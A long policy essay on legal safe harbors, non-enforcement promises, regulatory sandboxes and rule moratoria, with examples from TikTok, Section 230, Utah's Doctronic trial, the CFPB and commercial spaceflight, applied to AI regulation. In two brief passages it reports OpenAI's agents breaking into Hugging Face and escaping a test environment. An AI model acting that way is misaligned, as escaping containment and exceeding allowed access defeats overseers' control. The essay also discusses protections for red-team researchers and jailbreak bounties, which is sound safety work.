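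In 2024 Congress passed a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of its American business. The penalty was $5,000 for each user. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, so a company that served all of them risked about $850 billion. The law took effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

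President Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law let the president grant one 90-day extension, but only if he certified to Congress that a binding sale was in progress. In *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025) suggests that Trump may have avoided the extension because no sale was under way. Rozenshtein thinks that even a false certification would probably have protected the companies better than the order did.

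The attorney general then tried to strengthen the promise. In *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, a February 11 letter to Apple and Google, Bondi (2025) wrote that the department would not enforce the law for conduct up to April 5 and was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for that period. Both companies put TikTok back in their app stores.

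In the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters dated April 5, Bondi went further and told companies that they hadn't violated the law and could keep serving TikTok until June 19 without liability. She reasoned that the law should not be read to interfere with the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Apple and Google again received a promise that the government had given up its claims. Amazon, Microsoft and Akamai, which provide computing and network services, didn't receive one in April, although hosting companies faced larger potential penalties than app stores.

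A later government could probably sue. It would have five years from each violation, so the first claims expire in January 2030, a year after the next president takes office. Apple and Google's best argument is that the attorney general has broad power to settle the government's claims, and a settlement normally stays binding. This argument might protect their conduct before February 11. But the February letter also gave up claims over the following 53 days, which on Price's account means excusing violations that hadn't happened yet. Neither company appears to have given anything in exchange.

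Companies could also use the defence available to people whom officials have told that their conduct is legal. The April letters help them because Bondi went beyond promising not to prosecute. But a company must have relied on the advice reasonably, and Rozenshtein doubts that these companies could show they did. Several had cut TikTok off on January 19, which suggests that they understood the law, and they had excellent lawyers. *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* calls Bondi's reasoning perhaps the broadest claim of executive power that any president or Justice Department has made. Rozenshtein (2025) adds in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the law is too clear to contain the exception Bondi found in it.

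Akamai told its investors in February 2025 that it had no assurance of escaping liability. Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The TikTok ban that wasn't* that this uncertainty gave the White House leverage over the companies on unrelated matters, because Trump could change his mind at any time. An AI developer that relied on similar letters would have the same problem. It might hesitate to report a dangerous flaw, or to criticize a government plan to use its models, if officials could respond by reviving an old claim.

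Trump kept extending the deadline, and in September 2025 he certified that ByteDance had begun a sale that met the law's terms. In January 2026 a new company, owned mostly by American investors, took over TikTok's US operations. ByteDance kept 19.9% of it, just under the law's 20% limit. Two investors in TikTok's competitors sued that March, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026). They argued that the extensions were unlawful and that ByteDance still controlled the app's recommendation algorithm.

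The investors try to get around *Heckler* by relying on the law's requirement that the attorney general investigate violations. The government replied that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that gave them a right to sue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* records that in July the appeals court left these objections to the judges who will hear the whole case, which was still pending in November. Even if the sale is lawful, it doesn't erase earlier violations.

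Officials have less freedom once a court has approved an arrangement. The Justice Department asked a federal judge to end a 2019 agreement with TikTok's predecessor over children's data. In September 2026 the judge refused to do so on the department's request alone and wanted to know its reasons, Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reported.

### What a safe harbor asks for in return

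A legislature can repeal a safe harbor, but repeal usually affects only what happens afterward. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges presume a new statute doesn't attach new liability to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. A company that met the safe harbor's conditions before the repeal is therefore much safer than one that relied on a non-enforcement letter. The conditions determine what the public gets in return, and they can differ widely, as two American internet laws show.

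Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what someone else posts on it. Congress was responding to a New York court's ruling that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had protected a service that didn't moderate, so companies had a legal reason not to look for harmful posts. Section 230 removed that reason and separately protects good-faith decisions to take material down.

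A website doesn't have to moderate to get section 230's main protection. In 1995 somebody posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly asked AOL for help. In 1997 an appeals court held that section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. In 2019 another court ruled for the dating app Grindr, where a man's former boyfriend had impersonated him and sent hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace. The man said he had complained to Grindr about a hundred times. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes, and some courts allow claims about a product's own design. Otherwise, careful and careless websites receive the same immunity, so any reason to be careful has to come from users, advertisers or employees.

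Section 512, passed in 1998, protects online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright, but only if the services meet specific conditions. A website that hosts videos must name an agent to receive complaints, remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it, and have a working policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It doesn't have to search for infringement. A user who thinks a removal was mistaken can object, and the site generally restores the video unless the copyright owner sues.

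These conditions led sites across the internet to set up complaint systems, but they also encourage sites to remove too much, because a site may lose its protection by leaving up an unlawful video but not by taking down a lawful one. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, and YouTube had little reason to argue. An AI developer whose immunity depended on blocking dangerous answers would likewise have a reason to block harmless questions about medicine or computer security.

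Conditions also work only if companies are worse off without the protection. The internet provider Cox lost its safe harbor because it hadn't really enforced its policy on repeat infringers. In March 2026, in a separate case brought by record companies, the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable merely for continuing to serve known infringers. Internet providers now have much less reason to meet the safe harbor conditions in section 512.

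A hypothetical example shows how these rules affect an AI developer's spending on safety. The developer's model has a 3% chance of causing a $1 billion accident. A $10 million test would reduce that chance to 1%, and a further $4 million safeguard would reduce it to 0.5%. The table shows the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars, including what it would have to pay after an accident.

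| Legal rule | No precautions | Test only | Test and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 30 | 20 | 19 |
| Immunity without conditions | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Immunity if it runs the test | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| Immunity if it runs the test; otherwise pays a fifth of the harm | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The developer takes both precautions under full liability and neither under unconditional immunity. If immunity is conditional on running the test, the developer runs it but skips the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm for $4 million. In the last row, victims recover only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because they can't prove what caused it or because the company runs out of money. The immunity is then worth less than the test costs, so the developer skips both the test and the safeguard.

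### Protection for people who test AI

Outside researchers who look for dangers in AI systems need protection too. A developer's terms of service may forbid users from getting its model to give instructions for a weapon, but a researcher might have to try this to test the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows rules on reporting flaws. It also asked them to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with outside bodies such as universities helping to decide who qualifies. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter in support. The image company Midjourney had recently banned an artist who showed that its system could produce close copies of film scenes.

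Existing law only partly protects people who test AI systems. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. This is also a non-enforcement policy, and companies can still sue. It concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or encourages self-harm.

Researchers also sought an exemption from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and suspended accounts, which an exemption wouldn't have changed. Congress hasn't passed a safe harbor for AI safety research, which leaves much of the decision to the developers.

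Developers have mostly invited selected people to run specific tests. In August 2024, for instance, Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for finding a way around its models' safeguards that worked across many dangerous subjects. Such programs find flaws, but the company chooses the testers and what they test. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a standard promise that AI companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it authorize good-faith testing, agree not to sue over it and waive terms of service that would forbid it.

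The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish what they find. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, seek out users' private data or endanger the public. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act, so a developer that breaks its promises could attract regulators' attention. Uninvited researchers using ordinary accounts have much weaker protection.

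These safe harbors are easier to defend than most because the researcher remains liable for deliberate harm, and the public learns about dangers that the developer may have missed or chosen not to disclose.

### Liability shields for AI developers

Developers have more to gain from laws that protect them from liability when their products injure people. State and federal lawmakers have offered several such protections since 2025. Section 230 is unlikely to protect developers, because it covers what other people write, and a chatbot generates its own answers.

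| Measure | What a developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Discover its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, or through internal review while following a recognized risk framework | A defense when the state attorney general seeks penalties | Signed in June 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish a model's specification and an account of its design and testing; tell professional users about known failures; update this within 30 days of a new version or newly found failure | Immunity from civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client; none for recklessness or fraud | Introduced in the Senate in June 2025; not passed |
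| California SB 813, as introduced | Have a model certified by a private body that the state has approved | A defense against claims for injury or property damage | Stalled in a state Senate committee in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety, security and transparency reports; avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Protection from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Before the state Senate in April 2026; OpenAI in favor, Anthropic against |

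The best argument for a shield is that ordinary liability can leave a developer worse off for testing its model. If a company finds that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice and releases it with a warning, an injured patient's lawyer can use the test results in court, while a competitor that never ran the test has no results to be used against it. A shield that requires testing and publication gives the company that tests more legal protection than the one that doesn't. It is also a more reliable version of the bargain in the publishing game, where the developer released its tests only if it could trust what the government would do next.

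The RISE Act applies this argument where it is most convincing. If a developer tells radiologists that its model often misses small tumors in children, a radiologist can check those scans by hand. A patient can still sue a radiologist who ignores the warning. The developer must keep its disclosures current, but it could leave the flaw unrepaired for years without losing its immunity.

The Illinois bill is much harder to justify. Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen that kills 200 people, and its developer had published its reports but carelessly skipped a test that most of its competitors run. The victims' families would have to prove that the developer was reckless, not just careless. The people most likely to die in such an attack never agreed to use the model and couldn't have protected themselves by reading a safety report. If liability does little to prevent the worst disasters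 because no company can pay for them, that is a good reason to require precautions directly, but a poor reason to excuse a developer from paying what it can.

The strongest objection to all such shields is that a legislature has to choose the conditions in advance, and a developer that meets them loses much of its legal reason to do more. It might run the required test, for example, but skip a safeguard that the law doesn't require. This matters more for AI than for copyright complaints, because a test that covered the main dangers when the law passed may miss those of the next model. Certification could help, since a certifier can change its tests without a new law. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, they may all avoid the strictest one.

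A weaker shield would avoid some of this. Certification could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overcome by showing that the developer knew of a danger the certifier hadn't tested for. The developer would still have a reason to act on what it learned.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was another compromise, this time for nuclear power. It capped what reactor owners could owe after an accident but required them to carry insurance. Congress later required the owner of every large reactor to contribute to a common fund if an accident at another reactor exceeded that insurance. This gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety and gives victims a source of compensation. The AI bills also offer protection from liability, but they don't set up a common fund to compensate victims.

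## Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator excuses firms from some rules or penalties during a supervised trial. Unlike a statutory safe harbor, a sandbox covers only the firms that the regulator admits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox, for financial firms, in 2016. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (2022), Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan counted sandboxes in 57 countries. Several governments now offer or plan similar trials for AI.

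### The steps of a trial

Utah has used its sandbox for AI that renews prescriptions. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills normally needs a licensed professional to authorize more. Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, wanted its AI to authorize renewals, which Utah's licensing laws didn't allow.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires a company applying to the state's AI office to show that it has the skill and money to run the trial, a plan for limiting the risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. Doctronic argued that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors, and that prescription renewals take up the time of the doctors they have. It also cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with a doctor's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That evidence is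 weaker than it sounds, because Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study and urgent care is a different job from renewing prescriptions.

If the office selects the company, the two agree on a plan with the agency whose rules it would affect. In Doctronic's case, all three signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025. It limits the AI to renewing existing prescriptions for drugs on a fixed list, for up to 90 days at a time. In return, the licensing division promised not to punish Doctronic, or the doctor whose name appears on the renewals, for letting AI authorize them. All other laws still apply, and patients harmed by the AI can still sue.

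During the trial, Doctronic sends the office monthly figures on how many requests its AI approved and refused, and how often the doctors who reviewed those decisions agreed with them. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and the office audits it. The trial lasts twelve months. The agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, and Utah law now allows two. When the exemption ends, the ordinary licensing rules apply again, and Doctronic has thirty days to file a final report.

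Every year the office must tell a legislative committee what it has learned and which laws it would change. The public gets this knowledge, along with the service itself, in return for the exemption.

Utah could ask for all this only because it had a licensing law. It could have punished Doctronic, so it could demand data and a limited list of drugs in exchange for promising not to. A sandbox therefore depends on the power to regulate, and a government that had already given up that power over AI would have no exemption to trade for information.

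### The evidence from finance

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of a sandbox, examined whether the British sandbox helped financial technology firms attract investors. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. Entry also improved their chances of survival and increased their patenting.

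The FCA chooses participants that offer real innovation and a benefit to consumers. Investors may like these qualities too, so the same firms might have raised more money even without the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues deal with part of this problem by comparing firms that had already entered with firms the FCA admitted in later batches. The FCA chose both groups, so its preference for promising firms can't by itself explain the difference in funding between them.

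But firms also choose when to apply. A firm may enter the sandbox just as it gets a product ready to sell, which is when it would look for investors anyway. Comparing early and late entrants doesn't fully rule out that possibility.

Investors may also read admission as a sign that the regulator has vetted the firm. If so, some of the extra money might otherwise have gone to firms outside the sandbox, although Hellmann and colleagues found evidence of benefits to the wider industry. Utah tries to stop companies from using its name to promote themselves. Doctronic may not mention its agreement in advertising without permission, and the agreement states that it isn't an endorsement.

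Funding, survival and patents don't measure whether customers lost money, and there is more argument than data on that question. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* reports that supporters expect consumers to benefit, while consumer advocates and some state attorneys general have objected to the length and scope of the exemptions.

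It is also hard to tell how often regulators change their rules because of a trial. In one case, Utah's AI office studied mental health chatbots and gave one company an exemption. What the state learned led the legislature to add rules in 2025 requiring such chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricting the sale of users' data.

### How long the exemptions lasted at the CFPB

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal law on loans and other financial products, adopted two policies in September 2019. Under one, it issued no-action letters, in which it promised not to act against specified conduct by a company. Under the other, the *Policy on the Compliance Assistance Sandbox* (2019), it offered approvals under lending statutes. Such an approval protects a company that relies on it in good faith, even against lawsuits from its customers.

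Upstart, whose AI helps decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, had held a no-action letter since 2017 and received a new one in 2020. The main worry about such software is that it may discriminate, for instance by relying on facts about applicants that are closely linked to race. The 2020 letter promised that the CFPB wouldn't act against Upstart's model under federal rules on lending discrimination or on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Only the CFPB made this promise, so borrowers could still sue.

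The early results looked good for consumers. In 2019 the CFPB published figures from Upstart in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. Upstart produced these figures itself, but the CFPB might not have seen them without the no-action letter.

The letter also required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them. In April 2022, Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB (2022) replied that it needed time to evaluate them, and Upstart asked to end the letter instead. The June order ending the letter, as quoted by Banking Dive, described the changes as "time-sensitive" and incompatible with a proper review.

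Upstart gave up its protection because it was slowing the company down, not because the regulator had broken a promise. Afterward, Upstart could change its model without asking the regulator, at its own legal risk. Many AI companies would face the same choice far more often. If a developer updates its model every few weeks, a careful review will always be a version behind, but without a review the regulator won't know what it has exempted.

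The CFPB was also losing interest. In May 2022 it said that its no-action letters and sandbox had "proved to be ineffective". That summer it ended the sandbox approval of Payactiv, a company that lets workers draw their wages early. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reported that 96 organizations and individuals had criticized the approval the previous October. Both 2019 policies expired on September 30. According to ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022), the CFPB said that they hadn't advanced innovation that helps consumers and weren't transparent enough. The letters had only ever covered four products and services, according to Mondaq's *New action on no-action letters*.

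In January 2025, ten days before a new president took office, the CFPB brought back both policies on stricter terms. A no-action letter would now lapse automatically if the company materially changed its product, as Upstart had needed to do. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB reboots policy statements for no-action letters and compliance assistance sandbox approvals* (2025) warned that the new leadership could rescind the policies immediately.

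The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) lasted four months. The agency's new leadership withdrew it on May 12, along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents* (2025) criticized such guidance for often burdening companies without going through the rulemaking procedure. The sandbox policy was also guidance, although it offered companies relief from burdens.

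A company that planned its business around these programs would have seen them open, close, reopen and close again in under six years. The approvals given under lending statutes were more reliable than the letters in one respect, because those statutes protect what a company did in good faith before the CFPB withdrew its approval, though not what it does afterward.

### Who can end an exemption for AI

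The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires member states to set up AI sandboxes by August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the deadline by a year, as *MARLA* (2026) notes. If a company in a sandbox keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator can't fine it for breaking the AI Act, but the company remains liable for any damage to others.

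At the end of the sandbox, the regulator writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The public sees this report only if both the company and the regulator agree. But regulators must publish at least a summary of their annual reports, which cover incidents and lessons learned.

The offer may not attract many companies at first. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, begin on December 2, 2027, four months after the deadline for opening the sandboxes. Until then, relief from fines is worth little to the makers of these systems, so they would join mainly for advice. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists attracting companies as one of three challenges, along with regulators' capacity and coordination.

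The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) makes a firmer commitment by forbidding the attorney general and state agencies from punishing a participant for breaking a waived rule during the test. Participants report every quarter on how their systems perform and how they are addressing the risks. The state can't waive its core prohibitions on AI, such as the ban on systems meant to encourage suicide or violence.

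The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (July 2026) describes powers that ministers want from Parliament to suspend or modify legislation for approved trials. If a trial went well, the government could propose making the change permanent. One planned sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, would bring several regulators together. The government has already launched an advisory version, starting with legal services, but its *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes help with existing rules, not exemptions from them.

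US Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal sandbox run by the White House science office. The U.S. Congress' *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) would let companies ask the office to waive federal agencies' rules. The agency behind a rule would have 90 days to decide, or 120 with an extension. If the agency didn't answer, the office could assume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the office could overrule it on appeal.

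The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the override and to what it called automatic waivers, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*. Cruz answered that a sandbox "is not a free pass", because companies would still have to follow the law. The waivers wouldn't be entirely automatic, since the office could proceed if an agency didn't respond but wouldn't have to. Consumers would also keep their existing rights to sue for damages. But Public Citizen is right to worry about the override, because it would let the office overrule the Food and Drug Administration on the safety of a medical device. The program's stated purposes are AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. They don't include safety, although the bill does require officials to weigh risks to health.

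| Scheme | What the company gets | Who can end it | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 57 | No fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan and guidance | The national regulator | A significant risk to health, safety or basic rights that nobody can effectively reduce |
| Utah | Freedom from agreed rules for 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year | The state AI office | Any reason |
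| Texas | Freedom from waived rules for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | The state's information technology department; other agencies can recommend removal | Undue risk to public safety or welfare, or breach of a law that still applies |
| UK proposal | Suspended or modified legislation for a limited time | Not yet specified | Risks that emerge during testing |
| SANDBOX Act bill | Freedom from waived federal rules for two years, renewable up to ten | The White House science office | A breach of the agreement that the company fails to correct within 30 days |

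The SANDBOX Act would create the most durable exemption, which is its main weakness as a safety policy. Suppose a company keeps every term of its agreement, but after six months doctors discover that its AI misreads scans of patients with a rare condition. Utah could end such an exemption the same day. Under the bill, the science office would have no ground for revoking the waiver until it came up for renewal eighteen months later, and a court could review an earlier revocation. The agency could try to write a new rule, or a patient could ask a court to intervene, but both would take time. An agency could avoid this delay by insisting that the agreement require the company to stop if a serious danger appears.

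Neither Utah nor the SANDBOX Act would compensate a company for an exemption withdrawn early. The bill excludes claims under the statute that let the thrifts in *Winstar* sue the government for breaking its promises. Doctronic accepted Utah's terms anyway, probably because it already had the software and stood to lose little if the trial ended. A company that first had to build a $500 million factory would want a stronger promise.

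Freedom to end a trial also helps only if the regulator is willing to use it. In April 2026, three months after Doctronic's service opened, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter. State officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The trial was still running in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing medical records. The office may have had good reasons to continue, but it had negotiated the exemption, so it was judging its own decision.

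### Whether a trial can contain a frontier model

A sandbox is safe when the regulator can keep harm small, notice it and stop it. For example, Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions only for certain drugs, and only for people who have taken them before. If the AI makes a mistake, the company knows which patient is affected, and a doctor may be able to correct it.

A general-purpose frontier model is much harder to confine. Suppose a regulator lets a thousand people in Utah try a new model, and one of them uses it to help make a pathogen. The victims could live anywhere, and ending the trial wouldn't stop the disease. A regulator also can't recall a model once its weights have leaked. Even without a malicious user, an AI agent may act outside the trial, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

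A sandbox trial may also be too small to reveal rare harms. If each use of a model has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that the chance is below one in 10,000, a regulator therefore needs about 30,000 uses without a disaster, which a trial of prescription renewals might reach. But if people used a model a billion times a day, even a one-in-a-billion chance would mean about one disaster a day. To be equally confident that the chance is below that level, the regulator would need about three billion uses without a disaster, and a trial that large is hardly different from a general release.

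The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the trial resembles later use. People who want to build weapons are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised test. A regulator would learn more about that danger by paying experts to attempt the same thing under secure conditions.

A sandbox may also have no rule to waive. No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, so the SANDBOX Act could offer developers waivers only for particular uses, such as medicine or aviation. In Europe, the final law allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, but doesn't require it to. According to a Council of the EU document on the original proposal, the office would set one up from 2028, and its oversight would extend to many systems built on general-purpose models. Article 57 is written for AI systems, so a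 trial might test a medical assistant built on a frontier model without testing everything else the model can do.

A sandbox suits a single use like this much better than it suits the whole model. The regulator can list what the assistant may do, choose who uses it and compare its decisions with those of doctors. But if the developer replaces the underlying model during the trial, the earlier results may no longer apply, and the regulator faces the same problem it had with Upstart.

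A trial of the model itself would have to control access. The developer could keep the weights on secure computers, admit only approved users and let government scientists test for dangerous abilities before each expansion of access. Drug trials work somewhat like this. American law generally forbids selling a new drug without approval, but lets companies give it to volunteers under a research exemption. Companies run these trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise. A frontier developer that is already free to release its model doesn't have that reason to accept limits, so a legislature would first have to forbid release without approval.

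## Laws that forbid new rules for a fixed period

A learning period stops a regulator from writing new rules for a whole industry until a fixed date, whereas a sandbox excuses a few chosen firms from existing rules. The United States has tried a learning period for private spaceflight for more than twenty years, and ICLE uses it as a model for AI.

### Private spaceflight since 2004

In 2004, after SpaceShipOne made the first private human spaceflight, Congress gave the federal government power to regulate the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. The same law barred the government from using most of that power for eight years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the aim was to let a new industry grow with fewer regulatory burdens.

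The ban applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches. The ban covers only rules to protect the people on board, so the FAA has always been free to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. As the FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains, the agency also sets rules for crew training and requires life support and fire suppression. A company must show that its vehicle works in a real test flight before it carries passengers, but the FAA doesn't certify any spacecraft as safe for passengers.

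Congress made an exception that lets the FAA restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or has contributed to an event that posed a high risk of either. The FAA must identify the event that justifies the rule.

Passengers get information in place of safety standards. A company must tell them in writing that the government hasn't certified the vehicle. It must describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and disclose the safety record of its own vehicle and of others that have carried people to space. After a chance to ask questions, passengers sign a consent form, which the FAA checks before launch. The company and its passengers also waive legal claims against each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) notes.

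The ban was originally set to last eight years, but Congress has extended it every time it was about to end. Congress moved the end date to October 2015 in 2012, and then, after a stopgap of a few months in 2015, moved it to October 2023. Short extensions in 2023 and 2024 kept the ban in place until January 1, 2025. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defense bill to extend it to January 1, 2028, which will bring its total length to twenty-three years.

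### What the flights have shown

By May 2025, American companies had flown 51 commercial missions with people on board, and had flown more of them since 2021 than in the previous seventeen years. No passenger, government astronaut or bystander had died.

In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight after the copilot unlocked its movable tail too early. The copilot died and the pilot was badly hurt. Federal accident investigators faulted the builder for not guarding against a single human error, but they didn't recommend new regulations. The accident met the terms of the exception, so the FAA could have written a rule, but it chose not to.

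There have been too few flights to draw strong conclusions about safety. One fatal accident in 36 suborbital launches is a rate of 2.78%, but one more would have doubled it. NASA, which buys seats for its own astronauts, accepts a spacecraft only if the estimated chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. A company would need about 800 flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident from flights alone that a vehicle meets that limit, by the same arithmetic as for sandbox trials. The entire industry has flown 51 missions, in several quite different vehicles.

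This partly supports the industry. With so few flights, officials can't tell from the accident record which rules would save lives. But at that rate, a few more years of waiting won't produce a useful record either. NASA judges designs by engineering analysis instead, and SpaceX has launched both NASA's astronauts and private customers. So one part of the government was setting safety standards for crews while the industry was supposedly too young for another part to do so. NASA was acting as a customer, though, and a customer can tailor its demands to one contract more easily than a regulator can write a rule for everybody.

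### The dispute over whether the learning is finished

In 2015 Congress told the FAA to work with companies on voluntary safety standards, and to report on what would show that the industry and the agency were ready for rules. In 2017 the FAA published a list of indicators, such as the number of companies flying, the reasons people fly and whether companies report safety problems to one another, but it set no targets for them. In 2023 a RAND Corporation review that Congress had required the FAA to commission concluded that the list didn't allow a scientifically valid assessment.

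In September 2023 the FAA told Congress that it believed both sides were ready. It had set up a committee in April 2023 to help prepare the rules, and expected to publish a final rule about five years after that. So even if the ban had ended on time, passengers would probably have had no federal safety standard until 2028. RAND also recommended letting the ban end, with more money for the FAA.

The industry disagreed. All the American companies that fly people sat on the FAA's standing advisory committee and agreed that the learning period was crucial. The committee said the industry wouldn't be ready until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that early rules could freeze designs before companies had found safer ones, much as ICLE argues about medical software. SpaceX also said the FAA could barely keep up with licensing launches.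 Government auditors did find that the office had trouble filling its posts, but the problem remained after two decades of waiting, and Congress could address it by paying for more staff.

In April 2025, the committee the FAA had set up to prepare the rules reported that it saw no urgent need for a new safety framework because the industry was still at an early stage.

### Whether the period taught anyone anything

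Companies learned a good deal, and three of them can now launch people into space. Their record so far is respectable, though nobody can know what it would have been under federal rules.

The government and the industry as a whole learned much less. The ban on new rules was supposed to give companies time to agree on shared safety standards. The FAA found their progress slower than expected and suggested that the lack of rules had given them little reason to hurry. RAND didn't find that the ban had helped to produce standards, useful measures of safety or readiness for regulation. The industry replied that standards had developed slowly because flights had been slow to start. That explanation is plausible for the years before 2018, when hardly anyone was flying, but less plausible for the years since.

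The arrangement was also poorly designed for learning, because it gave almost nobody a duty to find anything out. Space companies worry that data about accidents and near misses will help their competitors, and the law doesn't protect the safety data they share with the government the way it protects airlines' data. Congress didn't ask for the readiness reports until eleven years into the ban, and it asked for no new ones when it extended the ban in December 2024. In 2025 the FAA shut down its standing advisory committee.

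The period without new rules will also outlast the ban, because the FAA has said it will begin developing rules when the ban ends. If the steps after the committee's report take about three years, as the agency estimated, a final rule would arrive around 2031. A fatal accident with famous passengers could lead to a rule much sooner, but probably a worse one. This arrangement may be tolerable for an industry that carries a few dozen people a year.

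A more important difference between spaceflight and AI is that the people the spaceflight law leaves unprotected have been told of the risk and have agreed in writing to fly. A law that copied this for AI would stop regulators from protecting a developer's willing, well-informed users, but would still let them protect everyone else, including the potential victims of an AI-designed pathogen. The exception for proven dangers would also need changing, because waiting for a death makes some sense when one accident can kill six people, but not when it might kill a million. The part of the exception that lets the regulator act after a near miss would be more useful. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 might have qualified.

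### Two bans on taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is a comparable law with little bearing on safety. It barred American states and cities for three years from taxing internet access, and from taxing online trade in ways that singled it out. States that already taxed access could continue. The act also created a commission to study the question, but in 2000 the commission fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban anyway, let it lapse in late 2003, restored it about a year later, extended it for seven years in 2007 and made it permanent in 2016. The exemption for states with older taxes ended in mid-2020.

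The ban was probably harmless, and it may have done some good by keeping internet access cheap. If it was a mistake, the states lost some revenue, but no danger was building up in the meantime, and Congress can let them collect the tax again at any time.

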